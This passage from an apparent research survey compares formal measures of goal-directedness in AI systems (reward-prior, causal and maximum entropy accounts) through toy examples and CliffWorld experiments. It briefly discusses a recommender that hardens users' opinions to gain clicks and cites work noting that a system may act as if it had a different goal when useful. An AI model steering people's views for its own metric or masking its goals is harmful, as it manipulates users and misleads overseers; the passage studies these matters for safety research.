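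### One decision with two options

The formulas of Orseau and colleagues bear out Kenton and colleagues' objection that behaviour can't reveal a goal when a system has very few possible behaviours. Suppose a system chooses between left and right, always in the same situation, and goes right $T$ times in a row. For a device with $A$ possible actions in a single situation, the probability of the run is

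$$M_d = \frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i T_i!}{(T+A-1)!},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of times the system took action $i$. Here $A = 2$, and the two counts are $T$ and 0, so

$$M_d = \frac{1!\;T!\;0!}{(T+1)!} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

For the agent hypothesis, suppose the system is equally likely to want to go right or to want to go left. With two options there is only one way to make a mistake, so a run with $m$ mistakes has probability

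$$\pi_u = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{m}^{-1}.$$

A system that wants to go right has made no mistakes, and one that wants to go left has made $T$ mistakes. The binomial coefficient is 1 in both cases, so

$$M_g = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T+1} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

The run is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the probability that the system is an agent stays at 1/2 however long the observer watches.

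Both hypotheses also give the same probability to a run in which the system is inconsistent. If it goes right $k$ times out of $T$, that probability is $1/\left((T+1)\binom{T}{k}\right)$. The weights of the two goals don't affect this, because the observer allows for every error rate from 0 to 1, so a system with the goal of going left that always fails looks the same as one with the goal of going right that always succeeds. If the observer ruled out agents that are wrong more than half the time, the odds in favour of an agent still could never rise above 2 to 1.

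Xu and Rivera's measure gives the same result. If the rewards for left and right are independent draws from the same distribution, each option is best half the time. A random policy also picks each option half the time, so $G$ is 1.

Changing the environment can break the tie, as it did for the mouse on the ice. Behaviour is also more informative when it is observed in more than one situation. Suppose a mouse always goes towards cheese it can see, which is on the left in 10 trials and on the right in 10. A device average that treats these as separate situations gives the run a probability of $1/11 \times 1/11 = 1/121$. An agent hypothesis whose possible goals are getting the cheese and missing it gives 1/21, so the odds are nearly 6 to 1 in favour of an agent. After 100 trials split the same way, they are about 26 to 1. Most of this advantage would disappear if the observer added the reflex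 "go towards the cheese" to the list of devices.

### The thermostat

Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, and a short calculation gives a similar result. Suppose an observer takes five readings when the room is too cold and five when it is too warm. The thermostat turns the heater on every time it is cold and off every time it is warm. If the device hypothesis treats cold and warm as separate situations, it gives this record a probability of 1/36. An agent hypothesis with two possible goals, keeping the room near the set temperature or keeping it away, gives 1/11. The odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of an agent, which is weak evidence.

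Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. In a cold room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on, and it would leave it on as the room got colder. Because the thermostat would not adapt to the change, it is not an agent on the causal account.

The reward-prior account gives the same classification if the observer sees this happen. After ten more readings, all of them cold, the thermostat has made the right choice in only 10 of 20 cases, whichever of the two goals it is assumed to have. The agent hypothesis now gives the whole record a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, whereas the device hypothesis gives it 1 in 96. The odds are now about 40,000 to 1 in favour of a device. The two accounts therefore disagreed originally partly because they use different data.

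The causal account classifies a broken thermostat and a working one the same way, even though the working one clearly does more to control the temperature. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, whatever the input, and point out that one can describe it as wanting the room at 20°C. Neither thermostat adapts to a reversed heater, so on the causal account neither is an agent by itself.

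### Frozen policies

The same question arises for a trained program that no longer learns. AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and outputs a move. As Orseau and colleagues point out, it plays Go at a high level even without searching through continuations. Although the network is entirely reactive, the reward-prior account makes it a strong candidate for an agent, because its goal is much simpler to describe than its weights.

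If someone reversed the rules so that the player with the lower score wins, the network would keep playing for a high score because it cannot detect the change. Retraining it under the new rules would produce a different network. In general, Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as an agent, but not the learned policy after training has ended.

Here the accounts can still disagree after the change. "It wants a high score" predicts the network's moves even with the rules reversed, so an observer could still call the network an agent, though one with an unhelpful goal. If each stone instead landed somewhere other than the chosen point, the network's moves would no longer make sense as attempts to get a high score, and the agent description would fail as it did for the thermostat.

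A frozen network with a memory can still adapt its behaviour to what happened earlier in the same run. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how one defines an episode.

### Should the creation process count?

Kenton and colleagues extend the causal account by including the process that created a system. If a thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact, that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

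One argument for the causal account is that it separates design from accident. Suppose a plumber picks a rock out of a pile because it is the right size to block a pipe, and an identical rock rolls into an identical pipe by chance. The rocks behave the same way, so we can't tell them apart by observing their behaviour. But if the first pipe had been wider, the plumber would have picked a bigger rock. Only the first rock's position has a goal behind it, and we can use the causal account to locate that goal.

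The extended account also helps developers predict the result of retraining a program, which they could not do by studying the frozen program alone. If they change what the program's actions do and train it again, they can expect a policy suited to the new conditions.

Critics can reply that this attributes the goal to the wrong thing. In a LessWrong response to the post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov argued that most readers think of agents as physical systems. Some theories of what exists treat an object and its history as a single thing, but he expected most readers to find this highly counterintuitive. He also objected to asking whether a "learned policy" is an agent, because a policy is either an abstract description of behaviour or a stored copy of that description. He would apply the word "agent" to the physical object that acts on the policy.

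*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related criticism of approaches that model agents from the outside, among which it lists the work of Kenton and colleagues. It argues that these approaches leave out how an action begins within the system. The criticism also applies to the reward-prior account, and it is especially pressing for a trained program, because training may have ended years ago and what the program does next depends on its weights and inputs.

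More seriously, the program and its training process may appear to have different goals. Suppose developers reward a program for finding cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. When they stop training it and move the cheese, the program still goes to that corner. If they had put the cheese elsewhere during training, the program would have learned to go there, so experiments on the training process identify cheese as the goal. But someone watching the trained program in the new mazes will conclude that its goal is to reach the corner.

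MacDermott and colleagues suggest distinguishing true goals, which still predict behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the original conditions. By this standard, the corner is the frozen program's true goal and the cheese is a spurious one. The creation process therefore seems like the right place to look to explain why a policy exists, but it can be a poor guide to what the policy will do in new surroundings.

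Stating how long a system has to adapt avoids some of this dispute. *Agency from a causal perspective*, which shares three authors with the paper by Kenton and colleagues, borrows Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. On this view, agency comes in degrees and has several dimensions. A human is more agentic than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than a human does, but it has far fewer options. These comparisons are more informative than simply saying that the thermostat and the network are not agents.

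### Adapting erratically

The causal account excludes the simplest systems that adapt to changes without pursuing any consistent goal. A mouse that switches direction whenever anything changes will also do so when its choice makes no difference, so the arrow into its policy is not terminal. But a mouse that is slightly more selective about when it switches can pass the test.

Suppose this mouse tries to go to the side where the cheese usually is, and ignores whether the floor reverses its steps. If its choice makes no difference, or if its position doesn't affect whether it gets cheese, it goes right. The table compares its behaviour with that of a mouse that successfully seeks cheese, in the four deterministic worlds where the choice matters.

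| Floor | Cheese | Cheese-seeking mouse | Erratic mouse | Does the erratic mouse get cheese? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the choice | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| Follows the choice | Left | Left | Left | Yes |
| Reverses the choice | Right | Left | Right | No |
| Reverses the choice | Left | Right | Left | No |

The erratic mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, and stops doing so when its choice has no effect. The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy is therefore terminal, and the procedure gives this mouse the same labels as the cheese-seeking one. But no reward that depends only on the mouse's final position and whether it gets cheese can explain its choices. In the first world, it chooses the right-hand square with cheese over the left-hand square without cheese. In the third world, it has the same two options and chooses the left-hand square.

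The causal account wrongly classifies this mouse as an agent, one of the false positives that can arise when a system doesn't respond optimally. The reward-prior account does better if the observer has data from all four worlds. Suppose there are ten trials in each world, devices can respond differently in each, and the four equally likely goals are to get the cheese, miss the cheese, reach the left-hand square and reach the right-hand square. The odds are then nearly 400 million to 1 that the erratic mouse is a device, and about 180 to 1 that the cheese-seeking mouse is an agent.

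Two changes to the causal account could help. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires an agent to be able to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. This would probably exclude the erratic mouse, which takes no account of the reversed floor, though checking this may require looking inside the system. *Agency from a causal perspective* instead suggests measuring how effectively a system adapts, for example by its regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one it achieves. If getting the cheese is worth 1, the erratic mouse has a regret of 0 on the normal floor and 1 on the reversed floor.

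### Adapting but performing badly

A weak chess player poses the opposite problem. Suppose a beginner plays badly, but starts giving pieces away when told that the aim is now to lose all their pieces. The beginner clearly has a goal and adapts to the new rules, so the causal account classifies them as an agent.

The reward-prior account may miss a beginner's goal of winning in a short record. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves, only one of which is best, and the beginner finds it 4 times in a game of 40 moves. This is three times as often as chance, but under the formula of Orseau and colleagues, the game is slightly less probable if the beginner is trying to win than if the moves are random. After ten games like this, the moves are about three million times more probable under the goal of winning than under random play. The method needs so much data partly because it treats all mistakes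 alike. A beginner is more likely to capture an undefended piece than to make a pointless move, and an observer who took this into account would probably recognise the goal sooner.

Neither account is too generous to the beginner unless an agent has to be competent. The causal account puts the beginner in the same category as a grandmaster, but any yes-or-no verdict would. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness should distinguish having a goal from having the capacity to reach it. They illustrate the difficulty with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. Neither account could detect the craving, because the stone has only one possible behaviour. Watching it gives no evidence for or against the craving, and it can't change its policy in an experiment.

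### The content recommender

A recommender system may change its users' opinions because this brings it more clicks, or it may change them as a side effect. Its recommendations can be identical in both cases.

Suppose a system chooses between a moderate article and an extreme one. It uses a model that predicts, from a user's original opinions, how many clicks each article will bring over the next month. The developers fit this model to past click data. The extreme article brings 30 clicks and the moderate one 20, because the extreme article hardens people's opinions and leads them to click on more articles of the same kind. The system recommends the extreme article.

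Now suppose that people like the extreme article as much as before, but it no longer affects their opinions. It then brings only 15 clicks over a month. The new data change the model, and the system switches to the moderate article. Its policy responds to how recommendations change people, so on the causal account the system influences their opinions in a goal-directed way. It changes opinions only as a means of getting predicted clicks.

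A second system uses a fixed formula to score each article by how much the user's original opinions suggest they will like it. The extreme article scores 6 and the moderate one 5, so this system also recommends the extreme article, and its users' opinions harden in the same way. But the system would still recommend the article if it stopped affecting people's opinions, so the influence on opinions is a side effect.

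Leventov drew a different causal graph for the recommender, with arrows from observed opinions to the models that the system learns from them. He similarly concluded that it matters how the developers build the click model. If they use a fixed formula instead of a model learned from data, a change in how people react to recommendations need not change the predicted clicks.

An observer who sees only the recommendations can't tell these two systems apart. "It wants more clicks", "it wants to make people more extreme" and "it wants to show people what they already like" all predict the extreme article, so the choice between them depends on the reward prior. The causal test can distinguish the systems if the experimenter changes only how people's opinions shift. If people also started to dislike extreme articles for some other reason, a switch to moderate ones would not be evidence of steering.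 The developers also have to refit the model and retrain the system after the change, because a system frozen between updates will not respond. As with the thermostat, the classification applies to the recommender together with the process that produces it. Influence that is only a side effect can still be harmful, since the users of both systems end up with the same opinions.

The following table compares the verdicts.

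| System | Reward-prior account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Informed human | Agent: a goal predicts a long and varied record | Agent: adapts when told of a change |
| Causal chain without adaptation | Device: a short rule predicts it | No agent: no mechanism responds to another |
| Rock in the pipe | Depends on the list of devices and the prior | Not an agent: a wider pipe doesn't change it |
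| One repeated choice between two options | Undecided: the probability stays at 1/2 | Agent if the choice adapts to its consequences |
| Thermostat | Borderline in normal use, device once the record includes a reversed heater | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its design process |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent: winning is a short description of its play | Not an agent alone, but an agent with its training process |
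| Erratic mouse | Device, given data from several worlds | Agent, which is too generous |
| Beginner at chess | Unclear after one game, agent after many | Agent: adapts to a new aim |
| Recommender with a model fitted to clicks | Can't tell steering from a side effect | Steers opinions as a means to predicted clicks |
| Recommender with a fixed formula | Can't tell steering from a side effect | Changes opinions only as a side effect |

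## Can goal-directedness be scored in a causal model without changing the environment?

The causal account requires an experimenter to change a system's surroundings and wait for it to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues also start from a causal graph, but they score a system's existing behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), follows Dennett's predictive test. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome helps predict what it does.

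An ordinary causal graph is enough to score goal-directedness, so nobody has to decide which variables are mechanisms. The graph doesn't have to contain a utility either, because the observer adds a hypothetical one that depends on a variable the system might care about, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese.

### Predicting behaviour from a utility

To test a utility, the observer has to know what behaviour it predicts. A system can pursue a goal clumsily, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of average utility that some policy can reach, not just the highest. At each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so the prediction assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. They adapt this idea from a method Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning.

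The result is a family of policies $\Pi_U$ for the utility $U$, running from the worst possible policy through purely random choice to the best. The score of an observed policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum covers the system's decisions. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes when it makes decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options it has. The score is the accuracy of the family member that best predicts the system's choices, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. It is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

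For a single decision, every policy in the family has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}.$$

When $\beta$ is 0, this policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it takes the best action more often, and when $\beta$ is negative, it favours the worst one.

Take the mouse that can see which side the cheese is on, and suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policy approaches the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when $\beta = \ln 2$. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then

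$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable once $\beta$ is infinite, so it scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 trials, a score of 0.19 per trial gives odds of about 47 to 1, and a score of 0.69 gives odds of about a million to 1.

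A program can find $\beta$ by comparing the average utility of the system with that of the model, raising $\beta$ if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. The mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. Starting from $\beta = 0$, where the model's average is 0, the program raises $\beta$ until the model also reaches 0.6. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong answer. If the system makes several decisions in a row, the program works backwards from the last one, as ordinary planning does, but replaces the value of the best next action with $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_d \exp(\beta Q(d))$, where $Q(d)$ is the value of action $d$. For large $\beta$ the two are almost the same.

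### Taking the best goal instead of an average

The observer often doesn't know which utility to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utilities and use the highest score. Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average over goals, so a goal with a prior weight of 1/1000 starts $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, behind a goal that the observer is certain of. MEG has no such penalty, and adding goals to the class can never lower the score.

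With this method, the observer doesn't have to choose weights, and the score for one utility doesn't depend on which others are on the list. But a large enough class of utilities will fit anything, so MacDermott and colleagues rely on restricting what the utility may depend on. The table applies the method to the mouse that can see the cheese, allowing every possible utility over the chosen variables.

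| Policy | Whether it gets the cheese | The square it ends up on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

With one variable, the score separates the policies into two that serve the possible goals and two that don't. With both variables, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the triviality problem returns. The choice of variables therefore serves much of the same purpose as the prior in Orseau and colleagues' definition.

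The class of utility functions sometimes has to include functions that depend on something the system can't affect. For example, a robot goes left or right as instructed and hears both instructions equally often. It scores 0 if the utility can depend only on its final position, but 0.69 if the utility can also depend on the instruction.

The two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example, a system made the same choice between left and right every time, and the formulas of Orseau and colleagues left the probability that it was an agent at 1/2. MEG gives this system the highest possible score if the utility may depend on where the system ends up, because a preference for being on the right predicts its choices perfectly and random guessing doesn't.

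The rock in the pipe shows a problem with comparing goals only with random choice. If the rock could have been any of four sizes and only one blocks the flow, its score for blocking the flow is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, again the maximum. If two of the four sizes block it, the score falls to 0.69, because the rock is then more likely to block the flow by chance. "It stays the same size" is a better explanation than either the goal or random choice, but the comparison doesn't include such a device.

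### Rescaling, influence and intermediate goals

Multiplying a utility by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. This is useful because utilities have no natural units. If the observer fixed $\beta$ at 1, the score would depend on the utility's scale. For the mouse that always approaches the cheese, the average log-probability would be −0.13, but doubling the utility would change it to −0.018. For the mouse that does so 80% of the time, doubling the utility would turn a prediction 0.166 nats better than chance into one 0.125 nats worse. MEG avoids this because $\beta$ halves when the utility doubles.

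The constant can also be negative. Multiplying a utility by −1 turns the best policy into the worst, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always seeks it. A thermostat that keeps making a room colder after someone rewires its heater also gets a perfect score for controlling the temperature. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. That version seems better for most purposes, because someone who wants to know whether a system pursues a particular goal will usually want to distinguish pursuing it from preventing it.

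The score is always 0 for a utility the system can't affect. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. A mouse therefore scores 0 for the goal of sunny weather, however sunny it is.

Rajcic and Søgaard dispute how much this achieves. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. They accept that the score is 0 but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. This is true, but it doesn't seem to be a problem if the score measures evidence. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so the score should be 0.

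In another example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suggest that the result depends on how one models the mouse's influence. But the same argument applies whenever all policies have the same average utility, even if they lead through different states. The score for ending up in the hole is therefore still 0, and it can be positive only if the utility also depends on the route.

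MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose that, once we know the values of some variables $S$, the system's decisions tell us nothing more about an outcome $T$. Then the score for $S$ is at least as high as the score for $T$. To prove it, they take any utility over $T$ and give each value of $S$ the average utility that follows from it:

$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\,U_T(t).$$

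Every policy has the same average under both utilities, so both predict the same behaviour. For every goal for $T$, there is therefore a goal for $S$ that can explain the behaviour equally well.

The score for $S$ can be strictly higher. Suppose a mouse chooses among three squares where it finds cheese with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and it picks the first and the last equally often but never the middle one. It gets cheese 30% of the time, as often as if it chose at random, so it scores 0 for cheese. A utility that favours the first and last squares gives the mouse a score of $\ln 3 - \ln 2 \approx 0.41$.

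The theorem means that an observer doesn't have to wait for distant outcomes. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. However, the observer has to measure everything about tomorrow that links today's decisions to next week. For the mouse that can see the cheese, the final square alone doesn't meet this condition, because whether the mouse eats also depends on where the cheese is. A mouse that always gets the cheese can therefore score 0.69 for cheese and 0 for its final square.

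But the theorem also shows that the score can't distinguish between the three mice on the ice. One wants the cheese, one wants the right-hand square and one wants nothing, but all three always try to go right, so each scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0.69 for the square.

### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind pushes it up an extra square with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. Using a laptop, they scored each policy twice, once for this known reward and once for the best utility that a small neural network could find.

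In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy except for a share of random moves.

| Share of random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero when behaviour is random, as they should, since random behaviour doesn't serve any goal. The known-utility score is already surprisingly low when only one move in ten is random. An optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in the other experiment, so if the settings were otherwise the same, that much randomness lowered the score by more than 90%.

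The likely cause is the assumption about mistakes. The model policies make a mistake less often when it would lose more utility, whereas random moves are equally common at the edge of a cliff and in the open. Suppose an agent makes two choices, with a utility of 10 at stake in the first and 1 in the second, and gets each wrong 10% of the time. The best $\beta$ is about 0.26. The model then predicts errors about 7% of the time in the first choice and 43% in the second. The score is 0.46, compared with 0.74 for a utility with equal stakes in both choices. A search over utilities can find one with equal stakes, which may explain why the unknown-utility scores in CliffWorld hold up so much better. A low score for a known utility can therefore reflect an unusual pattern of mistakes as well as weak pursuit of the goal.

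In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper attributes the lower known-utility scores to the ease of the task. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy, so it predicts the agent's behaviour more precisely than the true reward does. This explanation fits most of the scores, but the paper describes a steady fall in the known-utility score, which rises again from 16.8 to 18.9 at four squares.

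Another oddity in the first row is that the unknown-utility score, 34.3, is lower than the true reward's score, 37.8. The best utility in a class should score at least as high as any member, so if the network can represent the true reward, the search missed a better utility. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can happen because a search through a neural network's settings may stop at a local peak. The unknown-utility score is therefore only a lower bound, and a low value may mean that the search failed.

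### What the observer still has to supply

MEG doesn't require the system to learn or adapt, and it can be calculated from a record of the system's runs without full knowledge of its policy. But the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment. Someone who has only ever seen a mouse go towards the cheese can't tell whether going the other way would have worked just as well. So the measure still depends on experiments, but only with actions available in the present environment, not lasting changes to it. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments, and their own tests were small.

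The score depends on the choice of variables. If the utility is allowed to depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If the observer leaves out the variable the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't establish that a system has no goal. Describing the decisions in finer detail can raise the score, because the maximum is the sum of $\ln|D|$ over all decisions. A mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 0.69 with two directions and 1.39 with four. Scores from problems of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

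The score also covers only the situations the system actually gets into. Suppose two mice start at a fork. On the right is a maze with 20 two-way junctions, and a mouse gets cheese only if it takes the correct turn at every one. On the left is a room where nothing it does matters. Both mice would take every correct turn in the maze, but one goes right at the fork and the other goes left. The one that goes right scores $21\ln 2 \approx 14.6$ for cheese, and the other scores at most 0.69, although their policies differ only at the fork. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might solve this, but they leave it to future work.

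### Goals, abilities and other agents

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG equate goal-directedness with performance and ignore differences in ability. (Tom Everitt is an author of both papers.) They propose to measure how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{best performance its abilities allow} - \text{random performance}}.$$

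A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ if it could find it every time. If its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time, 80% is the best it can do, so it scores 1. A system that does worse than random gets a negative score.

The objection is partly right. MEG differs from performance, since the optimal policies in CliffWorld got very different scores for goals of different sizes. But it gives both of these mice 0.19 if the graph shows only where the cheese is. The observer can fix this case by adding the smell to the graph as the mouse's observation. Always following the smell is then the best available policy, and the mouse scores 0.69. Limited planning or memory would be harder to represent this way. Everitt and colleagues' measure covers more kinds of limitation, but the observer has to find out separately what the system can do.

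In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) share the concern about ability and add that a system with one goal may act as if it had another when that is useful to it. They argue for examining a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues had planned to move in that direction by letting the utility depend on a neural network's hidden states.

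Other agents cause a different difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that look for the same cheese and watch each other while deciding where to go. Each decision depends on the other, so the graph contains a loop and the usual factorisation fails. Methods from game theory can handle some such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could avoid the loop by treating one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's environment, but the score would then hold only while that policy stayed the same.

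*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects goal-directed systems, takes a more favourable view. It uses the measure to define goal-directedness and presents it as an answer to the worry that goals are a matter of interpretation, because it makes the interpretation explicit. It adds that a high score shows only that behaviour fits some utility, which may not be the system's own. The three mice on the ice, which all have the same score, are an example.

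## Can the two accounts be combined?

The three mice on the ice get the same maximum entropy score because the score depends on one policy in one environment. The causal account can distinguish them because it considers how a policy changes when the environment changes, but it doesn't require those changes to serve a consistent goal, so it wrongly classifies the erratic mouse as goal-directed. A natural way to combine the accounts is to record which policy a system adopts in each of several environments, which is called a response map, and then ask how well a reward drawn from a prior explains the whole map.

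### Scoring a response map

The fork from the discussion of Xu and Rivera's measure can illustrate the idea with a toy calculation, though this is not a tested method. In the original environment, left leads to A, and right leads to B, where the system chooses between C and D. In a second environment, left leads to B and right leads to A. The rewards for A, C and D are the same in both, and the system observes which environment it is in. With four policies in each environment, there are 16 response maps, and a uniform baseline gives each one a probability of 1/16.

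As before, the three rewards are independent draws from the same uniform distribution. If C is best, the optimal system goes right and chooses C in the first environment, and goes left and chooses C in the second. If D is best, it moves the same way but chooses D. If A is best, it goes left in the first environment and right in the second. At B it would choose the better of C and D in either environment, so this case splits evenly between two maps. The other 12 maps are never optimal. The table shows the four maps that can be optimal and two of the other 12.

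| First environment | Second environment | Ends at | Probability under reward sampling | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then C | Left, then C | C and C | 1/3 | 16/3 |
| Right, then D | Left, then D | D and D | 1/3 | 16/3 |
| Left (would choose C at B) | Right (would choose C at B) | A and A | 1/6 | 8/3 |
| Left (would choose D at B) | Right (would choose D at B) | A and A | 1/6 | 8/3 |
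| Right, then C | Right (would choose C at B) | C and A | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then C | Left, then D | C and D | 0 | 0 |

The fifth row is the fixed rule "right, then C", which scored 4/3 in the first environment alone. It now scores 0, because C would have to be better than A in one environment and worse in the other. The system in the last row adapts, so it passes a test that checks only whether the policy changes. Twelve of the 16 maps pass that test, but only four of them fit a single ranking of A, C and D.

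The calculation assumes that the system keeps its goal when the environment changes. If we drew new rewards for each environment, the ratio for a map would be the product of two separate ratios. The system that picks C and then D would score $4/3 \times 4/3 = 16/9$, the same as one that always picks C.

Scoring the whole map also avoids a difficulty with the causal account, whose result can depend on whether a modeller treats something as an input or as a mechanism. Suppose a sign at the start of the fork shows which way leads to B. If we treat the sign as an input, the system has a single policy covering both layouts. There are 16 such policies, with the same probabilities as the 16 response maps, so the ratios don't change. But this also means the score can't distinguish a system that learns the layout from one that reads the sign.

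Xu and Rivera allow for mistakes by sampling policies that are close to optimal. In a simple version for the fork, each of the four choices in a response map differs from the best one with probability 0.1. The ratio for always heading for C then falls from 5.33 to 3.56. The ratios for the fixed rule and for the system that picks C and then D rise from 0 to 0.59 and 0.78, respectively. A single mistake no longer rules out a goal completely, but the last two maps are still less likely under reward sampling than under the baseline.

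The results change if "close to optimal" means losing little reward. Picking C and then D is acceptable whenever C and D are worth nearly the same and A is not much better. With three uniform draws, the best two rewards differ by less than a tenth of the full range about 27% of the time. A generous tolerance would accept many of the maps that the strict version excludes.

### Rational in every context

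Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, also define agents by how they respond across environments, but without a prior over rewards. They use mechanised causal graphs, and a context is a setting of every mechanism except the system's own policy. For a given utility function, a "rationality relation" specifies which policies would be rational in each context. The main one they use is best response, which allows a policy $\tilde{s}$ in context $\tilde{c}$ only if

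$$\tilde{s} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{s}'} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}',\tilde{c}}[U].$$

A policy is rational in a context if no other policy has a higher expected utility there. A system is an agent with respect to $U$ if its policy is rational in every context. Other rationality relations could allow near-best responses or describe a particular learning rule, although a looser relation is easier to satisfy.

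The triviality problem returns here, because every policy is a best response to a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a constant utility yields no false predictions but also no informative ones. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two contexts, which excludes a rock because it does the same thing in every context.

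But the definition as worded doesn't exclude a constant utility. The erratic mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, and its choices are all best responses if it is indifferent to everything. Of the utilities over its position and the cheese, only a constant one fits its behaviour in all 16 deterministic worlds. The mouse therefore counts as a non-trivial agent, even though its supposed goal explains none of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' assumption that agents break ties in a fixed order would exclude this case, because an indifferent mouse would then always choose the same policy.

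Utilities with some ties are harder to judge. If C and D are both worth 1 in the fork and A is worth 0, the system that picks C and then D is rational in both environments. This is a reasonable description of the system, since it consistently avoids A.

Comparing each reward with a baseline distinguishes the two cases. If the system breaks ties at random, a constant reward gives each of the 16 maps a probability of 1/16, so the ratio is 1 and the behaviour is no evidence of a goal. The reward for avoiding A allows only four maps and gives each a probability of 1/4, so the ratio is 4. The system that picks C and then D scored 0 earlier only because a uniform prior gives exact ties no weight. If the observer instead gave the goal of avoiding A a weight above 1/4, the same system would score above 1. Combining the accounts therefore reduces the triviality problem, but the result still depends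 on the prior.

### When several agents act as one

Jørgensen and colleagues developed their definition to determine when a group of agents is itself an agent. They start with a detailed model of the group and look for a simpler model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker. The simpler model must correctly predict what happens both in ordinary conditions and when someone changes the mechanisms. If it does, and its decision-maker responds rationally to some utility, they treat the group as a collective agent.

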